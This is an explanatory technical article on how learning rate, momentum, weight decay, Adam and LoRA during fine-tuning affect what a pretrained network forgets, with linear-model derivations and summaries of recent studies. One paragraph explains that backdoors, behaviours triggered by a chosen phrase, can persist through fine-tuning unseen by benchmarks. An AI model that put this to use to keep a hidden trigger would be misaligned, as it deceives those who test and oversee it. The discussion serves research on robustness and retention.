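# How Learning Rate, Momentum and Weight Decay in Fine-Tuning Affect What a Pretrained Network Retains

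## Optimiser settings and what it means to retain a behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network on new data, usually a much smaller set. For example, a biologist might fine-tune an image classifier to tell bird species apart. The new training changes the same weights that the network's old abilities depend on, so the network may lose some of those abilities. How much it retains depends partly on the new data, the size of the network, and the settings of the optimiser, which is the procedure that uses training data to update the weights. These settings are the learning rate, momentum, weight decay, batch size and schedule. Whoever runs the training has to choose them, and often copies them from someone else's recipe.

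A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. Training requires a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. It gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss fastest, so training repeatedly moves the weights the opposite way. Pretraining runs this process on a very large general dataset, starting from random weights and ending at weights θ₀. Fine-tuning starts from θ₀ instead. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* that formally nothing else differs. When the new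 data are example answers that a language model must reproduce, the process is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The fine-tuning loss covers only the new data, so it doesn't reward the network for keeping old abilities. An old ability survives only if the updates happen not to disturb it. Forgetting is a drop in performance, after fine-tuning, on tasks the model could do before. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, call forgetting "catastrophic" only when the loss on data unrelated to the new task ends up much higher than it was. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, express total forgetting as the sum of the changes that each update makes to the loss on old tasks, which is why the size and number of updates matter.

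### The update rules

The simplest optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t it draws a small random sample of the training data, called a batch, computes the gradient gₜ of the average loss on that batch, and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The multiplier η is the learning rate. The batch size, B, is the number of examples in each batch. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and the variance of the noise is proportional to 1/B. An epoch is one pass through the data, so a run of E epochs over N examples takes EN/B steps. Halving the batch size at a fixed number of epochs doubles the number of steps.

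SGD with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, uₜ, and steps along that:

uₜ₊₁ = m uₜ + gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η uₜ₊₁

The momentum m lies between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.9. A gradient gₜ moves the weights by η gₜ immediately, by m η gₜ at the next step, by m² η gₜ at the step after that, and so on. These contributions add up to η/(1 − m) times the gradient. The factor η/(1 − m) is called the effective learning rate, and at m = 0.9 it is ten times η. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the learning rate is small, SGD with momentum behaves much like plain SGD run at η/(1 − m). Raising m while leaving η unchanged therefore raises the effective learning rate.

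Some authors write the first line with an extra factor, uₜ₊₁ = m uₜ + (1 − m) gₜ. The coefficients on each gradient then sum to η over all later steps, so momentum smooths the path without lengthening the total step. In a worked example with random noise around a constant gradient, Wang and colleagues show that momentum of 0.9 in this form cuts the variance of each step to about a nineteenth. It barely changes the variance of the weights after many steps, because successive steps share the same noise and that noise accumulates.

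Weight decay adds a pull on every weight toward zero:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ − ηλ θₜ

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the pull. For plain SGD this is the same as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. In pretraining from small random weights, zero is a natural place to pull toward. In fine-tuning it is not, or not obviously: the pretrained weights are somewhere else, and weight decay by itself moves the network away from them. Decay toward the starting point, known as L2-SP, replaces the last term with ηλ(θₜ − θ₀) and so pulls the network back to where fine-tuning began. (Layers that are new in fine-tuning have no pretrained value, and for these L2-SP keeps the pull toward zero.)

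Most language models now train with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

aₜ = β₁ aₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
sₜ = β₂ sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η âₜ/(√ŝₜ + ε) − ηλ θₜ

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change (0.9 and 0.999 by default), ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Because Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, each weight moves by at most roughly η in one step, whatever the scale of the gradients. The coefficient β₁ acts as momentum, but the factor (1 − β₁) makes aₜ an average rather than a sum, so the formula η/(1 − m) does not apply and raising β₁ from 0 to 0.9 does not multiply the total step by ten.

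*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced the last term of AdamW. Earlier software added the penalty to the loss, so Adam divided the pull toward zero by √ŝₜ along with the rest of the gradient, and weights with large gradients decayed less than others. AdamW applies the pull outside the division, so all weights decay at the same rate. For the formula above, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives λ = 0.01 as a common choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for training language models. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, the learning rate does not multiply the decay term, so the same λ produces a far stronger pull.

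A schedule changes the learning rate during a run. Warm-up raises it from near zero over the first steps, and learning-rate decay lowers it afterwards. The common pattern for language models is a linear warm-up followed by a decline along a cosine curve. Learning-rate decay is separate from weight decay, but it also weakens weight decay's pull toward zero, because η multiplies that pull in the formula above.

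LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it. This addition is the product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. Weight decay on A and B shrinks the addition, not W, so under LoRA ordinary weight decay pulls the model toward its pretrained weights.

### Four things that can remain

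Papers on forgetting use "retention" for several different quantities. The easiest to compute is the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, ‖θₜ − θ₀‖, which needs no test data but is also the hardest to interpret. In networks with batch normalisation, a layer type that rescales its inputs, multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Li and colleagues point out that weight decay can therefore shrink the weights a long way without altering what the network does. A small change to the weights in a sensitive direction, however, can alter the output a lot. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) examined whether weight distance could warn of forgetting while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Under three measures of distance, they found no noticeable difference in drift between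 the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that did not.

Another way to measure retention is to compare the network's features, the patterns of internal activity that an input produces, before and after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues take the main directions of activity in a layer at both points and compute the average angle between them, which is zero for identical models. In their runs on language models with a billion weights, a larger angle went with a larger loss of general ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found weaker support for measuring features. They trained a small network on pictures of digits and of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and compared how well different measurements predicted the damage on clothing. Changes in activations accounted for a little over half of the variance and changes in weights for between a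 third and three fifths, while a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved on the new task accounted for 96%. But they pooled runs of supervised training with runs of reinforcement learning (training on a reward for the model's own outputs), and activations drifted differently under the two. Within one kind of training, feature drift may well predict the damage better than those figures suggest.

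Features can also outlast behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English only. The model stopped writing good French within the first hundred steps, but its internal states still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones for some time afterwards.

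Most users take retention to mean that the model still scores well on benchmarks, which are standard tests of old abilities. But scores on different benchmarks can fall by different amounts, and an average hides this. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable at high learning rates, and most of the drop came from tests where the model had to write code, mathematics, answers that follow instructions, or refusals of harmful requests. This pattern does not always hold. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors by standard fine-tuning, it lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 9.4 on a test of instruction following. Llama-3-8B lost 3.6 and 21.7 points on the same tests after the same training.

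In the narrowest sense, retaining a behaviour means keeping an implanted one, which somebody deliberately trained into the model before the fine-tuning in question. An implanted behaviour can be welcome, such as refusing dangerous requests, or unwelcome, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger like an odd phrase or a patch of pixels. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. Benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so a fine-tuning recipe can preserve a model's benchmark scores whether or not it preserves the backdoor. The fine-tuning data usually do not contain the trigger either. In that case the model is not trained directly on the triggered output, and the backdoor persists or fades as a side effect of training on other inputs.

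### Equal steps or equal performance

If someone fine-tunes a model twice for a thousand steps, once at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and once at 10⁻⁵, the slower run will almost certainly forget less, because it is closer to a learning rate of zero, at which the model learns nothing and forgets nothing. In the experiment on invented authors, standard fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the new facts from 53.5% to 83.5% and lowered its average score on four benchmarks by 9.6 points. A small learning rate lowered that average by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. The small rate still lost fewer benchmark points per point of accuracy gained (about 0.12 against 0.32), though there is no reason to think that forgetting grows in proportion to learning, and the last points gained may cause the most forgetting.

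The alternative is to let each run continue until it reaches the same loss or score on the new task, then compare what each model retains. Rofin and colleagues did this with the loss on the SFT data and found that higher learning rates still left the models worse at unrelated tasks, so small steps have some advantage beyond teaching the model less. Comparing runs this way takes more computing time. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small English models until they reached a set loss on Spanish. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, so a tenth of the rate required ten times the steps. Lowering the rate further in that range brought no further benefit. The same proportionality matters for weight decay, because its total effect depends on η times λ times the number of steps. A slow run that continues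 until it catches up with a fast one therefore undergoes about as much decay, while at equal steps it would undergo much less.

"Equal training" is ambiguous when batch size varies, because runs with the same number of epochs make different numbers of updates. Joshi and colleagues trained their runs for two epochs, and they attribute the good results of small batches at low learning rates to the larger number of updates.

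Whether LoRA appears to retain more than full fine-tuning can depend on how the two are compared. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a sequence of tasks under one consistent protocol. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning, where all weights can change, and 0.6% with LoRA, but final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% against 59.5%. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced the usual finding that LoRA forgets less when each method runs at the single learning rate that is best for the new task. They then plotted learning against forgetting for every learning rate and every intermediate checkpoint. For any LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.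 Marek and colleagues, using one small learning rate for all methods, found a case where LoRA learned less and forgot more.

Researchers often choose each method's learning rate by its score on the new task. This does not ensure that the methods perform equally well on that task, and it can produce odd results. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with other methods that train few weights and found that LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings. It forgot most in one of the other three, where the selected learning rate was unusually high.

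Plotting the best available trade-offs, as Liu and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues do, avoids much of this, but it requires dozens of runs and shows what a method can do when carefully tuned rather than what it will do under a given recipe. Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when customers fine-tune a released model with default settings. But it is a poor test of whether a behaviour is robust, because a backdoor that survives a thousand steps at a tiny learning rate may have survived only because the model hardly changed.

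## What the update equations predict for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Its updates are simple enough to calculate by hand, and two weights are enough to show most of what the update rules imply about retention. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose pretraining ended at the weights (1, 1). The old task has input (1, 1) and target 2. The output for this input is the sum of the weights, so the pretrained model gets it exactly right. Fine-tuning adds one new example, with input (1, 0) and target 3. Its second input number is zero, so it constrains only the first weight.

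The loss on the new example is ½(w₁ − 3)², and its gradient is (w₁ − 3, 0). Each step of SGD therefore multiplies the gap between w₁ and 3 by (1 − η) and leaves w₂ alone. After T steps:

w₁ = 3 − 2(1 − η)^T
w₂ = 1

For any learning rate between 0 and 2, the gap shrinks to zero and the weights end at (3, 1). The old task's output is then 4 instead of 2. A smaller learning rate slows this damage but does not reduce it at convergence.

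The same thing happens in larger linear models. With a squared-error loss, the gradient from one example is the error on that example times its input. Every SGD update is then a combination of the new inputs, and so is the total change in the weights. In mathematical terms, the change lies in the span of the new inputs, which here is the line of multiples of (1, 0). Momentum only combines past gradients in different proportions, so it cannot take the weights off that line either. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, use this argument to show that SGD, with or without momentum, picks out one particular solution when a model has more weights than examples and many solutions fit the data. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give that solution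 for a model that starts from earlier weights θ₀:

θ_new = θ₀ + X⁺(y − Xθ₀)

The rows of X are the new inputs, y holds their targets, and X⁺ (the pseudo-inverse of X) turns the errors on the new data into the smallest weight change that removes them. SGD therefore ends at the solution nearest to the starting weights. In the example, this solution is (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1). Neither the learning rate nor the momentum appears in the formula.

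The formula assumes that training converges. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove that it does for linear regression when some setting of the weights fits every example exactly. For any fixed learning rate below 2/β, where β is the largest curvature of the loss on a single example, the expected loss after T steps is at most a constant divided by T. In the two-weight model β is 1, so the limit on the learning rate is 2.

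If no choice of weights fits every example, a constant learning rate does affect the final weights. Suppose the new input (1, 0) has the target 2 half the time and 4 the other half. SGD then keeps w₁ fluctuating around 3 with variance η/(2 − η), or a standard deviation of 0.23 at η = 0.1 and 0.07 at η = 0.01. At η = 0.1, this raises the average loss on the old task from 2 to about 2.03. The effect is small, and learning-rate decay removes it.

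The old and new tasks in the example do not conflict, because the weights (3, −1) solve both. SGD misses this solution because the new example contains no information about w₂. Fine-tuning still brings the weights closer to it, from a distance of 2.83 to 2, even though it ruins performance on the old task. Evron and colleagues prove that whenever one weight vector fits all the tasks, training on any of them to convergence never increases the distance to that vector. Alternating between the two tasks would eventually reach the shared solution, with the error on the old task halving each time the model is retrained on the new example. The amount forgotten in a single pass depends on the angle between the old and new inputs, which is 45 degrees in the example. There is no forgetting at right angles. Evron and colleagues find the most forgetting at intermediate angles, because if nearly parallel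 tasks share a solution, a model that has learned one needs to change little to learn the other.

### Settings that change the endpoint

Stopping early is the simplest way to limit the damage. w₁ is halfway to its target after about 7 steps at η = 0.1 and after about 69 at η = 0.01. Both runs are then at about (2, 1), with an error of 1 on each task, so the learning rate has affected only the number of steps taken.

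In a linear model with several weights, a lower learning rate can be offset by more steps only when the learning rates are small. Goh (2017) shows in *Why Momentum Really Works* that the remaining error along each main direction of curvature is multiplied by (1 − ηh) at each step, where h is the curvature in that direction. When η is small, the error after T steps is about e^(−ηhT) of its original size, so a run with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times the steps passes through nearly the same weights. For two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.1, training at η = 0.01 reduces the error in the steep direction to a thousandth of its original size by the time the error in the shallow one has halved. At η = 1.9, near the stability limit, the shallow error almost halves in three steps, while 73% of the steep error remains, with its sign flipped. Even in a linear model, two runs stopped early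 can therefore differ in what they have changed.

Decay toward the starting point (L2-SP) acts much like early stopping. The pull λ(w₁ − 1) balances the gradient at w₁ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), and w₂ stays at 1. As λ grows, the endpoint moves in a straight line from (3, 1) toward (1, 1), so in this example the model can only forget less by learning less. Only experiments can show whether L2-SP does better in real image classifiers.

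Ordinary weight decay changes both weights. The first settles at 3/(1 + λ). The second decays to zero, however small λ is, because it has no gradient to counteract the decay.

| Fine-tuning | Final weights | New output (target 3) | Old output (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| SGD to convergence, with or without momentum | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| SGD stopped halfway | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
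| Decay toward the starting point, λ = 0.1 | (2.82, 1) | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | (2.73, 0) | 2.73 | 2.73 |

Weight decay looks best on the old task only because, in this example, the decay of w₂ happens to cancel part of the rise in w₁. If the old task had depended on w₂ alone, weight decay would have erased it, while every other method in the table would have left it intact.

### How much an unused weight decays

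Complete erasure takes a very long time at the settings that people use for fine-tuning. If the gradient for a weight is always zero, the update rule reduces to multiplying the weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step. After T steps the fraction left is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλT)

With η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, λ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, ηλT is 0.0002, and the weight loses about 0.02% of its size. With η = 10⁻³, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, ηλT is 1, and only about 37% of the weight remains. If the learning rate follows a schedule, ηT becomes the sum of the learning rates over the run. Cosine decay to zero halves that sum, so 61% of the weight would remain in the second example.

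These figures are for the convention in which the learning rate multiplies the decay. *AdamW* in the PyTorch library follows this convention, and at its default settings (η = 0.001, λ = 0.01) an unused weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Under Loshchilov and Hutter's original rule, the factor per step is (1 − λ), so λ = 0.01 would leave 0.004% of the weight after 1,000 steps. Anyone who copies a value of λ from one recipe to another therefore needs to know which rule it was for.

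The older practice of adding the penalty to the loss before Adam rescales the gradient would be worse still for an unused weight. The penalty would be the only source of gradient for that weight, and Adam would scale it up so that the weight initially shrank by about η per step, almost regardless of λ.

### How far momentum and Adam move the weights

Momentum cannot change where SGD ends in the linear model, but it changes how fast SGD gets there. If the gradient g is constant, the running sum u levels off at g/(1 − m), the solution of u = mu + g. Each step then moves the weights by g times the effective learning rate η/(1 − m), which is 10η at m = 0.9 and 100η at m = 0.99. This applies to PyTorch's default form of momentum, which does not multiply the gradient by an extra factor of (1 − m).

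The running sum builds up gradually, reaching 90% of its final value after 22 steps at m = 0.9 but only after 229 steps at m = 0.99. Under a constant gradient, a run of 100 steps at m = 0.99 therefore moves the weights about 37 times as far as plain SGD, rather than 100 times. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) states that the approximation requires the gradient to change little while the sum builds up. This holds when either the momentum or the learning rate is small. The formula is inaccurate at high learning rates. In the two-weight model, Goh's analysis puts the stability limit at η = 2 + 2m, or 3.8 for m = 0.9. If only the effective learning rate mattered, the limit would be 0.2.

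Adam can change the endpoint as well as the speed, because it rescales the gradient of each weight separately. In the original example, the gradient for w₂ is exactly zero, so Adam also ends at (3, 1). If the new input is instead (2, 1), with target 8, the pretrained output is 3, and SGD moves the weights along (2, 1) until they reach (3, 2). The gradient for w₁ is always twice the gradient for w₂, but Adam divides each by its own typical size, so it changes both weights by equal amounts. If Adam converges, it ends at (2.67, 2.67), which also fits the new example, but the change in the weights is not parallel to the new input.

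This matters for inputs at right angles to the new one, such as (1, −2), where the pretrained model's output is −1. SGD preserves that output exactly, since 3 − 4 = −1, while Adam changes it to −2.67. But on the input (1, −1), Adam keeps the old output of 0 and SGD changes it to 1. The algebra therefore doesn't show that Adam is more destructive in general, only that it lacks SGD's guarantee that directions absent from the new data stay as they were.

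*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) splits the result of adaptive methods into two parts. The part in the span of the data converges to the same solution as gradient descent, while the part outside it settles at some value. In the example, Adam's total change is SGD's change of (2, 1) plus an extra (−0.33, 0.67). The extra change doesn't affect the new output, so the new data provide no gradient to undo it.

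Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate η in each step, so a weight whose gradients all have the same sign moves about ηT in T steps. If the signs are random, the steps mostly cancel, as in a random walk, and the typical distance is about η√T.

| Learning rate | Steps | Gradients agree in sign | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 10⁻³ | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

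Real gradients fall between these cases. In Wang and colleagues' example of SGD with noise around a constant gradient, the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the spread grows only with its square root. Roughly the same holds for Adam. If the noise is ten times the constant part, Adam's drift is about 0.1ηT, which exceeds the spread of η√T after about 100 steps. In a run of a thousand steps, even a weak but consistent signal in the fine-tuning data therefore largely determines where a weight ends up.

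The update to a rarely used weight can briefly exceed the limit of η. Kingma and Ba calculate that if a weight's gradient has been zero at every earlier step, the first nonzero gradient can move it by η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), about 3.2η at the default settings. After a long run of zeros, that one gradient moves the weight about 32η in total before its momentum decays.

At η = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, a thousand steps of weight decay shrink a weight of size 0.05 by 0.00001. Over the same steps, random gradients alone would move it about 60 times as far, and consistent ones up to 2,000 times as far. Weight decay is therefore very unlikely to be the direct cause of forgetting in a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate.

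### From distance to damage

To turn a change in the weights into an amount of forgetting, one needs to know how the old loss responds to it. Write Δ for the total change and L for the loss on the old task. The standard second-order (Taylor) approximation around the pretrained weights is

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss at θ₀ and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. If pretraining ended at a minimum of the old loss, g is zero and the forgetting is approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive this estimate and its upper limit, ½λ_max‖Δ‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H (the sharpness). The estimate reaches this limit only if Δ points along the sharpest direction.

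For a linear model with squared error, the estimate is exact. The old loss in the two-weight example is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². It curves most steeply along (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 2, and is flat along (1, −1). Fine-tuning moved the weights by (2, 0), a distance of 2, and the old loss rose by 2. A move of the same length along (1, 1) would have raised it by 4, the most possible for that length, and a move along (1, −1) would not have raised it at all. The weights could move any distance in the flat direction without harming the old task, which may be one reason why weight distance did not predict forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. In a given direction, though, halving Δ cuts the forgetting to a quarter.

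Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest treating Δ as random relative to the old task's Hessian, since a different task produced it. In a model with very many weights, a random direction has little overlap with the few sharp directions, so forgetting would be far below the limit and would depend more on average curvature than on sharpness. This is probably too optimistic for fine-tuning. In a linear model, the Hessian of the old loss comes from the old inputs and the SGD update comes from the new inputs, so if the two sets of inputs resemble each other, Δ tends to point in directions where the old loss is steep. The inputs plainly resemble each other when a language model pretrained on mostly English text is fine-tuned on English text.

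The zero-gradient assumption is also open to doubt. Liu and colleagues make it when they apply the same estimate to fine-tuning language models, reasoning that pretraining should end near a minimum of the pretraining loss. But arithmetic, for example, is only a small part of what that loss measures, so the model may not be at a minimum for arithmetic. The term gᵀΔ then remains, and if it is negative, fine-tuning improves the old ability. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approximation can be arbitrarily bad for a large Δ in a nonlinear network.

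*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) compares ordinary training with methods that estimate gradients from differences in the loss. It points out that the old loss depends only on the displacement Δ, however training produced it. H is fixed once pretraining ends, so where the estimate holds, an optimiser setting such as the learning rate can affect forgetting only by changing Δ.

When SGD trains a linear model to convergence on data the model can fit, Δ does not depend on the learning rate. Yet Rofin and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to the same loss forgot more at higher rates, as did Marek and colleagues, whose results agree with the linear model only at the lowest rates. Something the linear model leaves out must cause the extra forgetting at higher rates. The obvious candidate is that a neural network's gradients and curvature change as its weights move.

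## Why larger steps overwrite more in a neural network

In a linear model trained to convergence, the learning rate does not affect the solution SGD reaches. Rofin and colleagues argue that neural networks differ because a large step changes their internal features more per unit of loss removed than a small step does. A run with large steps has therefore altered more of the network by the time it has learned as much as a run with small steps.

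### Models with the same training loss

They fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the replies in Anthropic-HH that human judges had preferred. They used AdamW without weight decay and batches of 256 examples. The learning rate rose over the first 20 steps and then stayed constant, so differences in schedule could not affect the comparison. Each run ended when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, or after 30,000 steps at most. At intervals they tested the model on six multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense, which have little to do with the fine-tuning data.

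Every run lowered the average score on the six benchmarks. Among checkpoints with the same training loss, those from runs with higher learning rates scored lower. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the drop came at the very start, and scores then stayed roughly level while the training loss kept falling.

Two models with equal training loss may not have learned the task equally well, because one may do better on new examples. Rofin and colleagues chose training loss to compare models that had solved the same optimisation problem equally well. They acknowledge that their results therefore cannot be used to decide how to trade forgetting against performance on new examples. Their benchmarks are also multiple-choice, the kind on which performance fell least in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, so the damage to other abilities may have been worse.

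The ordering also held when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller models until they reached a set loss on Spanish, so it does not depend on this one setup.

### Measuring how far the features move

Rofin and colleagues measured feature drift in the residual stream, the vector of activity that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. They ran the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned one and collected the vectors at a given layer as the rows of two matrices. After subtracting the mean, they used a singular value decomposition to find the k directions along which each model's activity varies most. If these directions form the rows of Q_base and Q_FT, the mean principal angle is

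MPA = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product, which equals the cosine of the i-th angle between the two sets of directions. For example, if k is 2 and fine-tuning leaves one main direction unchanged but rotates the other 30 degrees out of the original plane, the MPA is 15 degrees. If fine-tuning only rotates the directions within their original plane, the MPA is zero. The MPA also does not reflect changes in the strength of the activity.

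At the same training loss, the angle was larger in runs with higher learning rates. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into many separate features, provided a check on whether the angle was meaningful. In Gemma 3, the change in these features correlated almost perfectly with the angle. Neither measure shows that drift causes forgetting, since a high learning rate could cause drift and forgetting independently.

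### The cost of a large step

The angle rose quickly at the start of fine-tuning and more slowly afterwards. Runs with different learning rates already differed in angle while their training losses were still similar, so Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 steps. For each update from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, they evaluated the model at points (1 − α)θₜ + αθₜ₊₁, with α from 0 to 1. On average, the angle grew roughly in proportion to α, while the loss followed a convex curve, falling more in the first part of the step than in the last. Larger steps therefore cause more drift per unit of loss reduction.

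Smaller steps reduce drift only if the gradient recomputed after each step gives a better direction than the old one. Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 0.5 and half of it lowers the loss by 0.375. The half-step achieves three quarters of the improvement for half the drift, but a second half-step in the same direction would lower the loss by only the remaining 0.125, and the model would end up exactly where the full step would have taken it.

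Larger steps might overwrite more in a network partly because they overshoot. In the original two-weight example, a single step at η = 1.5 takes w₁ from 1 past its target of 3 to 4. The loss is then 0.5 on the new example and 4.5 on the old task. A run with small steps reaches the same loss on the new example at w₁ = 2, where the old-task loss is only 0.5. In the linear model, this difference disappears if training continues to convergence. In a network, later steps may not restore the features that an overshoot disturbed.

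Larger steps also overwrite more because gradients are noisy. Each batch pushes the weights partly in a direction specific to its own examples, and many small steps average out these pushes better than a few large ones. With a tenth of the learning rate η and ten times as many steps T, a consistent gradient moves the weights just as far, but the random spread, which is proportional to η√T, is about a third as large. Both overshooting and noise become negligible as the learning rate approaches zero, which would explain why Marek and colleagues gained nothing by lowering an already small rate.

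If much of the damage comes from movement that the new task does not require, including old data in the loss should prevent it even at high learning rates. Marek and colleagues tested this by mixing English text into the Spanish batches, a technique called replay. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate and reach the target loss much sooner, with little forgetting. Large steps are therefore most destructive when nothing in the loss penalizes forgetting.

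### A network in which the learning rate changes the answer

The smallest model in which large steps have a lasting effect is the two-layer diagonal linear network. It is a linear model in which each coefficient β is the product of two trainable weights, u and v. It can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but it learns differently. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to β, one step of gradient descent gives

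u′ = u − ηgv
v′ = v − ηgu

Squaring both and subtracting gives

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

With very small steps, the imbalance between the two weights, u² − v², hardly changes over the whole run, because each step multiplies it by a factor that differs from 1 only by a term in η². Large steps shrink it considerably. Ten steps with η|g| = 0.5 leave about 6% of it, while a hundred steps with η|g| = 0.05 leave 78%.

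The imbalance affects how fast each coefficient learns. A small step changes β by about −ηg(u² + v²), and u² + v² equals √((u² − v²)² + 4β²). If the imbalance is large compared with β, and similar across coefficients, they all learn at about the same speed. The network then behaves like an ordinary linear model and stays near its starting point, which is called lazy training. If the imbalance is small, each coefficient learns at a speed proportional to its own size. In this case, called rich training or feature learning, large coefficients change quickly, coefficients near zero hardly move, and the network tends to fit the data with a few large coefficients.

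Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove what this means for the final weights. They start from a network whose output is zero and whose initial weights have scale α. When SGD converges, it ends close to the solution that infinitely small steps would have reached from a different scale, α_eff, where

α_eff² = α² × ∏ₜ |1 − η²gₜ²|

The product runs over all the steps, and each coefficient has its own α_eff. A large scale leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as in an ordinary linear model. A small scale leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually has many coefficients at zero. Raising the learning rate shrinks α_eff, which moves SGD from lazy toward rich training.

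Rofin and colleagues adapted this model to fine-tuning. They gave a network of 100 coefficients a set of "pretrained" features and trained it on a task that needed a different but overlapping set. There were fewer examples than coefficients, which meant that many different solutions fit the data. Training loss fell to nearly zero at both low and high learning rates, but the high rate erased much more of the pretrained features that the new task did not use. Here, unlike in the plain linear model, the learning rate affects forgetting even when training has converged.

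Even and colleagues state their theorem for a network that starts with an output of zero, though they say their proof technique extends to other starting points. The evidence for the pretrained case therefore comes from the simulation. The result also depends on how noisy the gradients are. With SGD, large steps shrink α_eff fairly evenly across the coefficients. With full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, large steps shrink α_eff most for the coefficients the task needs, which makes the sparse solution harder to find.

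The theory also predicts that halving the batch size has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. But Joshi and colleagues found that small batches caused no extra forgetting in large language models as long as the learning rate was low.

### Sharpness and the stability limit

Whether a learning rate counts as large depends on the curvature of the loss. As in the linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction of curvature a by (1 − ηa), so the error shrinks only if a is below 2/η. Training is therefore stable only if the sharpness, which is the largest curvature, is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is 22.2, and each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, so the error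 changes sign but shrinks. At η = 0.11 the limit is 18.2 and the factor is −1.2, so the error grows by a fifth at every step.

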